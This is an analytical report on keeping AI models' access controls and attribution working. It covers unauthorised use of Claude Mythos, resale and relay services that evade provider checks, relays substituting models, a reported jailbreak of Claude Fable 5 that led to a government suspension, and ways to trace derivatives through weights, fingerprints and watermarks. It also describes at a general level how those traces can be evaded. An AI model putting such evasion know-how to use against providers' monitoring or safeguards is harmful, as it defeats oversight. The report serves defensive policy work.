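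If repeated training runs and tests of this size still showed no difference between the models, developers could reasonably concentrate on visible errors and deliberate poisoning. If the preference still appeared when the derivative had written only 1% of the examples, a provider would have good reason to keep the output of its own model's derivatives out of its training data unless it knew exactly how they were trained.

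## Can permitted and unpermitted access be kept apart?

People who want to copy a closed model's abilities from its answers, or get its help with an attack, must be able to ask it questions. A provider that keeps its weights private therefore still has to keep these people off its service. In 2026, people got past providers' controls in several ways.

### A contractor's access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few uninvited people were using it too. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says they belonged to a private Discord chat and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an outside contractor.

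Anthropic confirmed much less. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, meaning systems that an outside supplier uses for its work with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. This was an early finding, stated one day after Bloomberg's report.

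The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. According to The Next Web, the group had used Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but weak evidence of what it did with that access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group combined the contractor's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. The group had reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid drawing Anthropic's attention.

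Stricter identity checks on customers would not have prevented this access, because the weak point was a supplier's employee who already had some legitimate access. Filters on dangerous requests would not have caught it either, since a request for a website is harmless. Only a few people gained access, and they had it for at most three weeks before Bloomberg's report. But the model was one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and Anthropic's statement suggests the company learned of the access from outsiders.

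### Accounts opened for resale

In the summer of 2026 Okta, which sells software for managing logins, described a service called Poison Claude. Its customers paid in cryptocurrency and got Claude for 5 to 15% of the official price. The operators said they collected cloud accounts that came with free credits and sent each customer's requests through one of them. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations. If so, the sign-up identity check that failed was a cloud partner's, not Anthropic's.

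Okta learned the service's size from a status page the operators had accidentally left public. It listed 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reports nearly 970 users for a similar service. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and believes there are many others, so these figures are a poor guide to the whole market.

The services were difficult to shut down. Okta alerted Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, whose network hid the location of Poison Claude's server. Cloudflare put a warning in front of the main website, but as of 16 July it had declined to act against the separate address that customers' software used.

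### Stolen logins

Other sellers offer accounts that belong to someone else. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Google's threat analysts found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on underground markets at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. John Hultquist, who leads the analysts, says this trade and the theft of computing power for running AI models have grown considerably in 2026. The report does not include the number of stolen accounts.

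In these cases the provider may have checked the customer's identity properly before a thief copied the password or API key. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the login. If the pharmacy chain's key were for sale, closing the chain's account would therefore hurt its pharmacists more than the thief's customer. Cancelling the stolen key and giving the chain a new one would do much less damage.

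Okta recommends replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials. Okta sells products for this, but the advice is sound because a stolen credential would soon stop working. It helps less against a reseller who opened the account himself, since he can keep obtaining new credentials.

### Relay servers used from China

In September, Markovic (2026) reported much larger numbers in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, based on a search by Team Cymru, a security company. These relays pool many accounts, so a provider can't see the people behind the accounts.

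The two figures in press coverage count servers, not users or accounts. The figure of 10,800 comes from Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning. Its count later passed 80,000. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from further searching and how much from new relays.

The number of users is harder to estimate. In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But many people can share an address, one person can use several, and these relays may not be typical.

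Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic. They uploaded about 81 GB and downloaded about 1.4 GB, which Team Cymru considers consistent with large-scale automated querying. Team Cymru could not read the traffic, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. Ordinary programming work would probably produce the same imbalance, because coding tools usually resend the whole conversation with each request, often with long files, and get back a short answer.

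Many relay customers seem to have ordinary reasons for using relays. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a market that includes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay as little as a tenth of the official price. Since September 2025, Anthropic's ban on customers in China has also covered companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by firms based there. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that relays accept Chinese payment services, which Anthropic generally does not. It also says nobody has confirmed claims that relay operators systematically collect and sell their customers' conversations.

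Ordinary customers make misuse harder to find. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes how relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms. A few requests for help with an attack may be hidden among thousands of homework questions, and if the provider closes the account, everyone using it moves to another.

### Going after the resellers

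Many resellers make little effort to hide. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Feldman et al. (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that these sales are illegal and that the US government already has the tools to go after the sellers.

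Pursuing sellers, unlike checking users, puts no burden on honest customers. But American authorities can't easily act against a seller in Beijing. Qian writes that unregistered AI services are illegal under Chinese rules, but that small operators mostly escape punishment and the government has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

American authorities could act more easily at home. The 304 relays in Team Cymru's traffic study ran on rented servers in the United States, and American cloud companies issue some of the credits that resellers exploit. But the trade would probably recover from losing a few sellers. Qian describes separate businesses that supply accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, and most of them would remain to supply new sellers.

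### What three relay services delivered

Relay customers can't be sure they are getting the model they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 relay services mentioned in the code behind 187 research papers, and audited three popular ones, which they call A, E and H. From September to December 2025 they sent the same questions, with the same settings, to each relay and to the official APIs. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each relay, and ran each test three times.

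The results in mathematics and science varied by relay. Service E scored 2.6 percentage points below the official APIs on average, H 6.5 points below and A 9.8 points below. The largest drops were on hard reasoning problems. On a set of competition mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through A than through Google.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from an American medical licensing exam correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the relays. One question concerned a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official model was right in all three runs, while all three relays gave the same wrong answer every time. If the pharmacy chain had tested its assistant on the official API and then switched to a relay to save money, its test results would be weak evidence of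 how the assistant now performs.

Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests with several kinds of jailbreak and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. Answers through the relays were sometimes more harmful than those through the official API and sometimes less. Against one jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through relay A and 0.02 through OpenAI, both very low. Against another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the relays. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards, since a less capable model may also give less useful answers to harmful requests.

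The identity test compared each relay's answers with those of a collection of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations the closest match was not the model that the relay claimed to sell, and in three more the match was unusually poor. These are some of the mismatches:

| Model sold | Relay | Closest match | Relay's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | Same as official |
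| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 9% above official |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | About 7 times official |

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six services of their own, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. If all 24 combinations were honest, that rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average (24 × 0.03 = 0.72), so chance is very unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But resemblance doesn't prove which model answered, and a mismatch between two versions of the same model may not harm the customer.

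Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did badly on the medical questions, passed the identity test on all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, a customer can get the real model and still get much worse answers.

Three relays chosen partly for their popularity can't represent the tens of thousands that Team Cymru counted, and the models tested are now old. But a second audit suggests the problem is wider. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account. They found gateways silently replacing models, losing earlier parts of conversations and charging amounts that differed from their published prices. Gateways can be legitimate, so even a customer who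 avoids the black market may have reason to check what they are getting.

### When the wrong provider gets the blame

Substitution also harms the provider whose model the relay claims to sell. Suppose a clinic buys "GPT-5" from a relay that uses a small open model instead, and a wrong answer injures a patient. The clinic's contract, software settings and records all name GPT-5, so OpenAI could lose customers even though its service never received the question.

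OpenAI could search its records for the clinic's question. Finding nothing would support its defence only if the records were complete and included requests that arrived through cloud partners. Privacy protections can make complete records harder to keep. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. A provider that doesn't keep its customers' conversations may have to rely on the customers' own records to show what its model produced.

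Research can mislead in the same way. Of the 187 papers that used relays, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. If one of them measured how well GPT-5 resists jailbreaks, it may have tested another model instead. The error can also make a provider's model look better than it is, as it would have for Google if someone had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only through the relays. A regulator should therefore find out which service produced a dangerous answer before acting against the provider named in the report.

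### How a customer can check which model answers

The customer can compare answers statistically by sending the same questions many times to the relay and to the official API, then calculating how likely the differences would be if one model had produced both sets. Lin and colleagues use questions whose answers vary little between runs of one model but differ between models. They also hold a 25-turn conversation in which they state a preference, change the subject, revise the preference and later ask for it. A service that has quietly dropped the earlier part of the conversation will probably give the wrong preference.

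A failed test is strong evidence but not proof. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services substitute models. Zhang and colleagues' identity test missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly accused 3% of honest services, so it would flag

(100 × 0.95) + (900 × 0.03) = 95 + 27 = 122 services,

of which 95, or 78%, would really be substituting. A second method, which looks for any statistical difference between two sets of answers, missed nearly 19% of substitutions.

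These error rates would probably be worse for a substitute distilled from the official model, because its answers would be closer to the official model's. Easy questions also do little to distinguish models. Qwen2.5-7B scored within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions, but 11 points below it on competition mathematics. A relay can also change models after the test, so Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks every day. The comparison also requires official access, which many relay users lack.

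Signed responses would avoid the guesswork. The provider would use a secret key to create a digital signature covering the question, the answer, the model's name and the time. Anyone could check it with the matching public key. A relay that used another model could not produce a valid signature, and if it altered the question or the answer, the signature would no longer match.

However, a signature proves only that the provider vouches for the answer. The provider could still run a weaker version under the same name. Signatures would also help relays that resell the real model, since their customers could confirm they were getting it. A provider may not want to make unauthorised access more trustworthy in this way.

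Hardware attestation goes further by checking the software that runs the model. A processor with a protected area calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the weights or program change, and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer can calculate the expected hash from the published weights if the model is open, but has to trust the provider's statement of which hash belongs to which model if it is closed. The provider also has to publish a new hash after every update, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and security.

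Zhang and colleagues say that running an open model oneself, or using one with hardware attestation, removes doubt about which model is answering. Neither step shows that the model answers medical questions well, so the pharmacy chain would still need to test its assistant. For closed models, they mainly advise using the official API wherever possible.

### What stricter identity checks cost

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such a check can stop a program that opens accounts in bulk. At one AI video company, Okta counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses.

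An imperfect identity check can still work if it makes resale unprofitable. Amazon offered new cloud customers up to $200 in credits. A reseller charging 5 to 15% of the official price could earn $10 to $30 from the full $200, so a check that added $20 to the cost of each account would remove much of the profit. The extra $20 would barely affect someone who had fraudulently obtained a $25,000 startup credit, which would bring in $1,250 to $3,750. Cloud companies should therefore examine applications for large credits much more carefully than ordinary sign-ups.

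Checking everyone would be expensive and would shut out many honest people. Suppose 1% of a million new accounts are for resale, and a check costs $1, stops 80% of resellers and wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants. The provider could instead check only the most suspicious 5% of accounts, which include 60% of the resellers:

| Invented figures | Check everyone | Check the suspicious 5% |
|---|---|---|
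| Resale accounts stopped | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 19,800 | 880 |
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

The selective check stops 60% as many resale accounts as checking everyone, at a twentieth of the cost, and rejects far fewer honest people. This is a good argument for Anthropic's selective approach on its ordinary service. Checking everyone is easier to justify for a model like Mythos, where a single wrong customer could do great harm.

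Identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk. Identity documents and face scans are valuable to thieves, and customers can't replace a face as they would a password. The Mercor breach exposed job candidates' personal information, which shows that such records can be at risk when a supplier holds them. A provider can reduce this risk by having the supplier delete the images after the check and keep only the result, but investigators would then have less evidence if they later suspected fraud.

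Stricter checks may also harm people who never use the model. Qian reports that the market responds to them by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks on someone else's behalf. The checks still have some use, because recruiting people costs more than running a program. But the harm falls partly on recruits who may not understand what others will do in their name.

Some demand for relays has legitimate causes that a provider could address. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the official tests. These measures would not meet a distiller's needs, but they would give some honest users less reason to use relays, where their traffic mixes with the distiller's.

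### Measuring the leaks

Public cases are a poor guide to how often access controls fail. Outsiders drew attention to the Mythos access, Poison Claude and the relay servers, but a provider that closes a stolen account within an hour has little reason to announce it. The known cases may therefore make detection look worse than it is, but they also leave out failures that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

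A more useful figure is the leak rate, the share of a service's use that comes from people the provider would not have approved. A provider can't count accounts that it hasn't detected, but it can estimate their number by comparing its own list with one that outsiders compiled independently:

estimated total = (found by provider × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both

If a provider has found 2,000 resale accounts and outsiders have found 500, of which 100 are also on the provider's list, then the provider has found an estimated fifth of all resale accounts, and the estimated total is 10,000. The true total would be higher if both searches tended to find the same careless resellers. Team Cymru has given its relay addresses to the affected providers, so those providers could start by publishing how many of the accounts behind those addresses they had flagged beforehand.

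Measuring the time to detection would show how much an intruder can do before losing access. An independent auditor could buy access from 100 resellers, send harmless but recognisable requests and record how long each account lasted. The auditor could also have a contractor, under supervision, share access to a restricted model. This second test would cover the boundary that failed in April, which the reseller test would not.

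Providers should report both figures separately for each model and level of safeguards, because the capability people obtain matters at least as much as how many people obtain it. One criminal using Mythos without its cyber safeguards could do much more harm than a thousand students using an ordinary Claude model through a relay, who may do no harm beyond breaking Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI could publish most of this without naming customers or revealing their detection methods. Amazon and Google would have to supply the figures for accounts on their own platforms. If audits repeatedly found that outsiders reached the restricted models very rarely and lost access within hours, vetting would largely work as its supporters claim. If outsiders typically kept access for weeks, as the Discord group may have done, a provider deciding how much time defenders had left would need to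 assume that some attackers already had access to its restricted model.

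## When one version fails, can it be traced and stopped without stopping the others?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models because of a reported weakness in one of them. It had released the public Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days, American officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's legal briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in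 real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to some American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic, quoted in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, that the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

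The government has explained its reasons only in outline. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the fault and disable the model. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Officials were also worried about AI and hacking in general. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies from the United States and four allies warned on 22 June that models able to overwhelm governments' and businesses' defences were months away. This warning may explain the government's haste, but it is not evidence about Fable.

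Anthropic later tried the reported tasks on weaker models. One of them, the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same exploit. If these results are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have downloaded Kimi instead.

The fault in this case was in one tier's safeguards, not in a derivative. Officials learned of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards, and their order shut down both Fable and Mythos. They had learned nothing new about Mythos, because its customers already worked without those safeguards. Mythos came back first, probably because the government could approve its customers one organisation at a time. Vetting therefore seems to have made it easier to restore access selectively, although it did not prevent the initial shutdown.

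The case makes it more plausible that a derivative's failure could lead officials to shut down a hosted service, since they were willing to act before anyone had publicly established how serious the fault was. But Fable and Mythos have the same weights and provider. A regulator would have weaker grounds for shutting down Fable over a third party's fine-tune of a different Anthropic model, and weaker still if nobody could show that the two were related.

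### Tracing a model to its base

Suppose a popular medical assistant, published anonymously on Hugging Face, starts recommending dangerous doses. Investigators suspect that someone made it from a base model whose developer also runs a regulated service.

If they can download the assistant, they can compare its weights with those of possible parents. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's parentage, because it changes the weights so slightly. If r is the size of the change divided by the size of the original weights, and the change points in an unrelated direction, then

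similarity = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²).

A change a tenth the size of the original weights leaves a similarity of 0.995. Lowering the similarity to 0.5 would take a change about 1.7 times as large as the original weights, which would amount to training a new model. The modelDNA tool's scores for fine-tunes and unrelated models fit this pattern.

Those scores are not error rates, however, and investigators need a very low error rate if they have many candidates. If a tool wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000 (an invented rate), comparing the assistant with all 61,386 base models in Hugging Face's recorded family network would produce about six false parents:

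61,386 × 0.0001 ≈ 6

Investigators could avoid most false matches by comparing only models of the same shape and by looking for other evidence before naming anyone. Someone who disguised the weights might still defeat a simple comparison. If the failing assistant is a merge of two models, identifying both doesn't show which one contributed the fault.

Comparing weights is least useful to the provider of a closed model, because unless the weights leak, the derivatives outside its control will be distilled, meaning trained on the model's outputs rather than built from its weights.

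Investigators can use behavioural tests to look for this kind of relationship, even when they can only put questions to the assistant through a website. They ask the assistant and the possible parent models the same questions and look for unusual similarities in the answers. The identity test that Zhang and colleagues used on relay services had error rates of 3% and 5%, but it would probably do worse here because it was meant to identify unaltered models, and people fine-tune a model to change its answers. Chance resemblances between unrelated models could also lead investigators to accuse the wrong developer.

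A developer can make a model easier to trace by embedding a fingerprint before release. Casper and colleagues describe two kinds. One is a faint pattern of noise across the weights, and the other is an unusual behaviour, such as giving a particular reply to a question that nobody else would think to ask. If the developer plants 20 such replies and later fine-tuning erases half of them, the remaining ten would still be convincing evidence, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to give even one. But surveys that Casper and colleagues cite find that it remains difficult to make such marks both durable and hard to notice. A distilled model may not acquire them at all, because the distiller has no reason to ask the secret questions. Each question and reply is also good evidence only until investigators publish it, because anyone can then train an unrelated model to give the same reply.

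Honest modifiers could make the search unnecessary by keeping cryptographic records that prove how they trained a model. The pharmacy chain could use these records to show which version of the base model it started from. An anonymous modifier is unlikely to keep them.

Even proof that the model was derived from the base model would not show that the base model caused the dangerous advice, so investigators would still have to compare the two models' answers.

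### Tracing an answer

Sometimes investigators have a page of dangerous advice but no model to examine. A watermark in the text may help them find out where it came from.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text that the company is adding to Claude. A language model often reaches a point where several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". A random number normally settles the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than chance would explain.

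To simplify, suppose that every such choice is between two equally good words. Text without the watermark will match the key half the time, so the probability that it matches on all of 20 choices is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million.

Now suppose someone edits a watermarked text and remakes half of its 20 choices at random. The ten untouched choices still match, and about five of the others match by chance. About 2% of ordinary texts also reach 15 matches out of 20, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone. In a text with 100 choices, the same editing leaves about 75 matches, and fewer than one in three million ordinary texts would reach that number. Light editing therefore does little to hide the origin of a long article, though Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

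Medical advice may be harder to trace than an essay. The watermark applies only where the model has a real choice of words, and a short answer about a dose is mostly a drug's name and some numbers. Computer code also leaves little choice, so the watermark would often be an unreliable way to tell which model wrote an exploit.

This kind of watermark also doesn't help trace most derivatives. The provider's software adds it while choosing words, and people who run a downloaded model can use software that doesn't add it. A model trained on watermarked answers might pick up traces of the pattern, but Anthropic says its key can't show whether a different AI wrote a text.

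The watermark is more useful for checking whether a regulated service was involved at all. If a relay service sold a clinic "Claude" but used a small open model, a long report without the watermark would support Anthropic's claim that Claude had not written it. The strength of that support depends on the model's age, because Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises marking from the start only for models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, and the company is still adding it to older ones. If the watermark is present, it shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't identify the customer, so Anthropic can't use it to find the account to close.

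### What each way of stopping a failure reaches

If someone misuses a hosted model, the provider can close that person's account without affecting other users. This is the most selective remedy available, but it doesn't repair the model, and the person may already have another account.

Changing the safeguards affects every user, though usually only for some requests. Anthropic's new classifier brought extra refusals in coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also had basic biology questions blocked after Fable came back.

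Withdrawing the model stops the failure completely on the provider's service, but it also stops all legitimate use. Customers may not know that they depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for tools that used Fable indirectly, such as sales software or a program set to adopt the newest model automatically. The firm also warned that a replacement might need its own review. If the pharmacy chain's assistant switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 overnight, it would keep answering customers, but the chain might never have tested the replacement on questions about doses.

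The closest equivalent to stopping a downloadable derivative is removing its file from the repository, which can be done for one version at a time. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), someone uploaded malware in May 2026 disguised as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. Hugging Face disabled the fake, which was in a separate repository from OpenAI's genuine model. By then the fake had topped the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the uploader had probably inflated that number. Researchers then found six more repositories with similar malware, some of them named after Qwen and DeepSeek models.

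Removal works much less well against someone who keeps uploading. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in which 175 accounts on Hugging Face hosted 3,501 pages that led visitors to malware. Hugging Face disabled the pages after the security company JFrog reported them. JFrog thinks the attackers expected each batch to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance. These pages didn't contain models, but someone could repost a stripped model under new names in a similar way.

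A repository can automatically block exact copies of a file it has removed. A quantized or slightly retrained copy is a different file, so the repository would have to compare weights to recognise it. But if it removed every derivative of Qwen because one gave dangerous advice, it would also remove thousands of harmless models. A repository can use parentage to decide which models to test, but it still has to test them for the fault.

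Such testing is easier for malicious files than for dangerous behaviour. The Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that security researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, attackers had hidden a Windows program in the model's file, outside the weights. His free tool can find such additions without running the model and make a clean copy with the original weights. This method cannot remove a fault in the weights themselves.

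To find dangerous behaviour, a hosting platform has to run each model and judge its answers. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to reliably identify and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many models. If a basic test cost $2 per model (an invented price), testing 3 million models would cost $6 million. Testing the 66,909 that remained after Wu and colleagues filtered out new, small and unpopular repositories would cost about $134,000. The cheaper search would miss obscure models but cover most of the widely used ones.

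No form of removal deletes the copies people already have. If a dangerous model gets 500 downloads a day and the repository removes it after ten days, up to 5,000 people may still have it. Removing it after two days would reduce this to 1,000. The repository could also leave a notice in place of the file, so that the pharmacy chain, for example, would learn of the fault when it looked for an update. The notice would not stop people who downloaded the model because it was dangerous from using it.

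### Whether the original developer would find out

A developer may never hear that a derivative of its model has failed. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the pharmacy chain's small fine-tune does not make the chain such a provider. Other rules might require the chain to report a patient's injury to a health regulator, but that regulator might not ask which base model the chain had used or see a reason to tell the model's developer.

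The developer is more likely to hear from a researcher, if it accepts their reports. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. This matters for derivatives because a researcher who finds wording that works on both Fable and an open model can warn both developers. But the programme doesn't cover biological weapons or a pharmacy assistant's mistakes about doses.

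A report also needs enough detail for the developer to reproduce the fault. Anthropic complained in June that it had received only a verbal account. The pharmacy chain could supply the exact question and answer, the assistant's standing instructions, the version of the base model and a copy of its own weights. The base model's developer could then ask its hosted service the same question that afternoon. If the service answered safely, the developer would have evidence to show a regulator before anyone ordered a suspension.

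CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants on models across the industry, judge how serious it was and decide how to disclose it safely. Testing across the industry would have been particularly useful in June, when officials needed to know whether Fable had produced any information that Kimi would not. If the two bodies also accepted reports about derivatives, they could pass them to developers who would not otherwise hear of them.

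### Rating the seriousness of a bypass

Anthropic responded to the June suspension by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a finding was. Its draft, published after Fable's return, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors set the level by adding up points for how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover.

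The capability gain score can override the other scores. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same discovery today would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

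On Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would also score zero, since eight other models could produce the same exploit. An official who accepted that score would have had little reason to suspend Fable and none to suspend Mythos. But the government had to decide on 12 June, and Anthropic did not publish its comparison until 30 June. A bypass that works on an easy task might also work on a much harder one, so officials could reasonably have wanted more tests before they relied on a low score. They might also have hesitated to accept a score from the company whose product was at risk. The scale could make their response more selective only if someone independent were ready to apply it within hours.

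The draft also allows assessors to raise the level above the calculated score, for example if no quick repair is possible, but not to lower it. This guards against a company playing down a dangerous finding, but it would do little to restrain an anxious government.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the framework scores nearly the same four things from zero to three, and that the gain in capability also matters most in this one. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable of attacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

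A score is more useful if officials have decided in advance how to respond to each level. CNAS suggests a range of responses, starting with repairing the individual fault. More serious cases might justify identity checks for users or broader changes to the safeguards, and the most serious might justify ending public access. If officials had followed such a plan in June, they could have required a new classifier first and resorted to suspension only if necessary. They would still have had to decide separately which versions to include, because a score for a bypass of Fable's safeguards doesn't show whether another model has the same fault.

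Derivatives complicate the scale because they change what attackers already have. Suppose a jailbreak makes Fable write an attack on hospital networks that no other available tool can write, so it scores highly. Six months later, someone publishes an open derivative, without safeguards, that can write the same attack. The jailbreak of Fable now scores zero, although hospitals are in more danger than before. The score correctly reflects that closing Fable would no longer keep the attack from anyone, but officials would be badly mistaken to take it as a sign of safety. Hospitals would need to repair their networks whether or not Fable stayed online.
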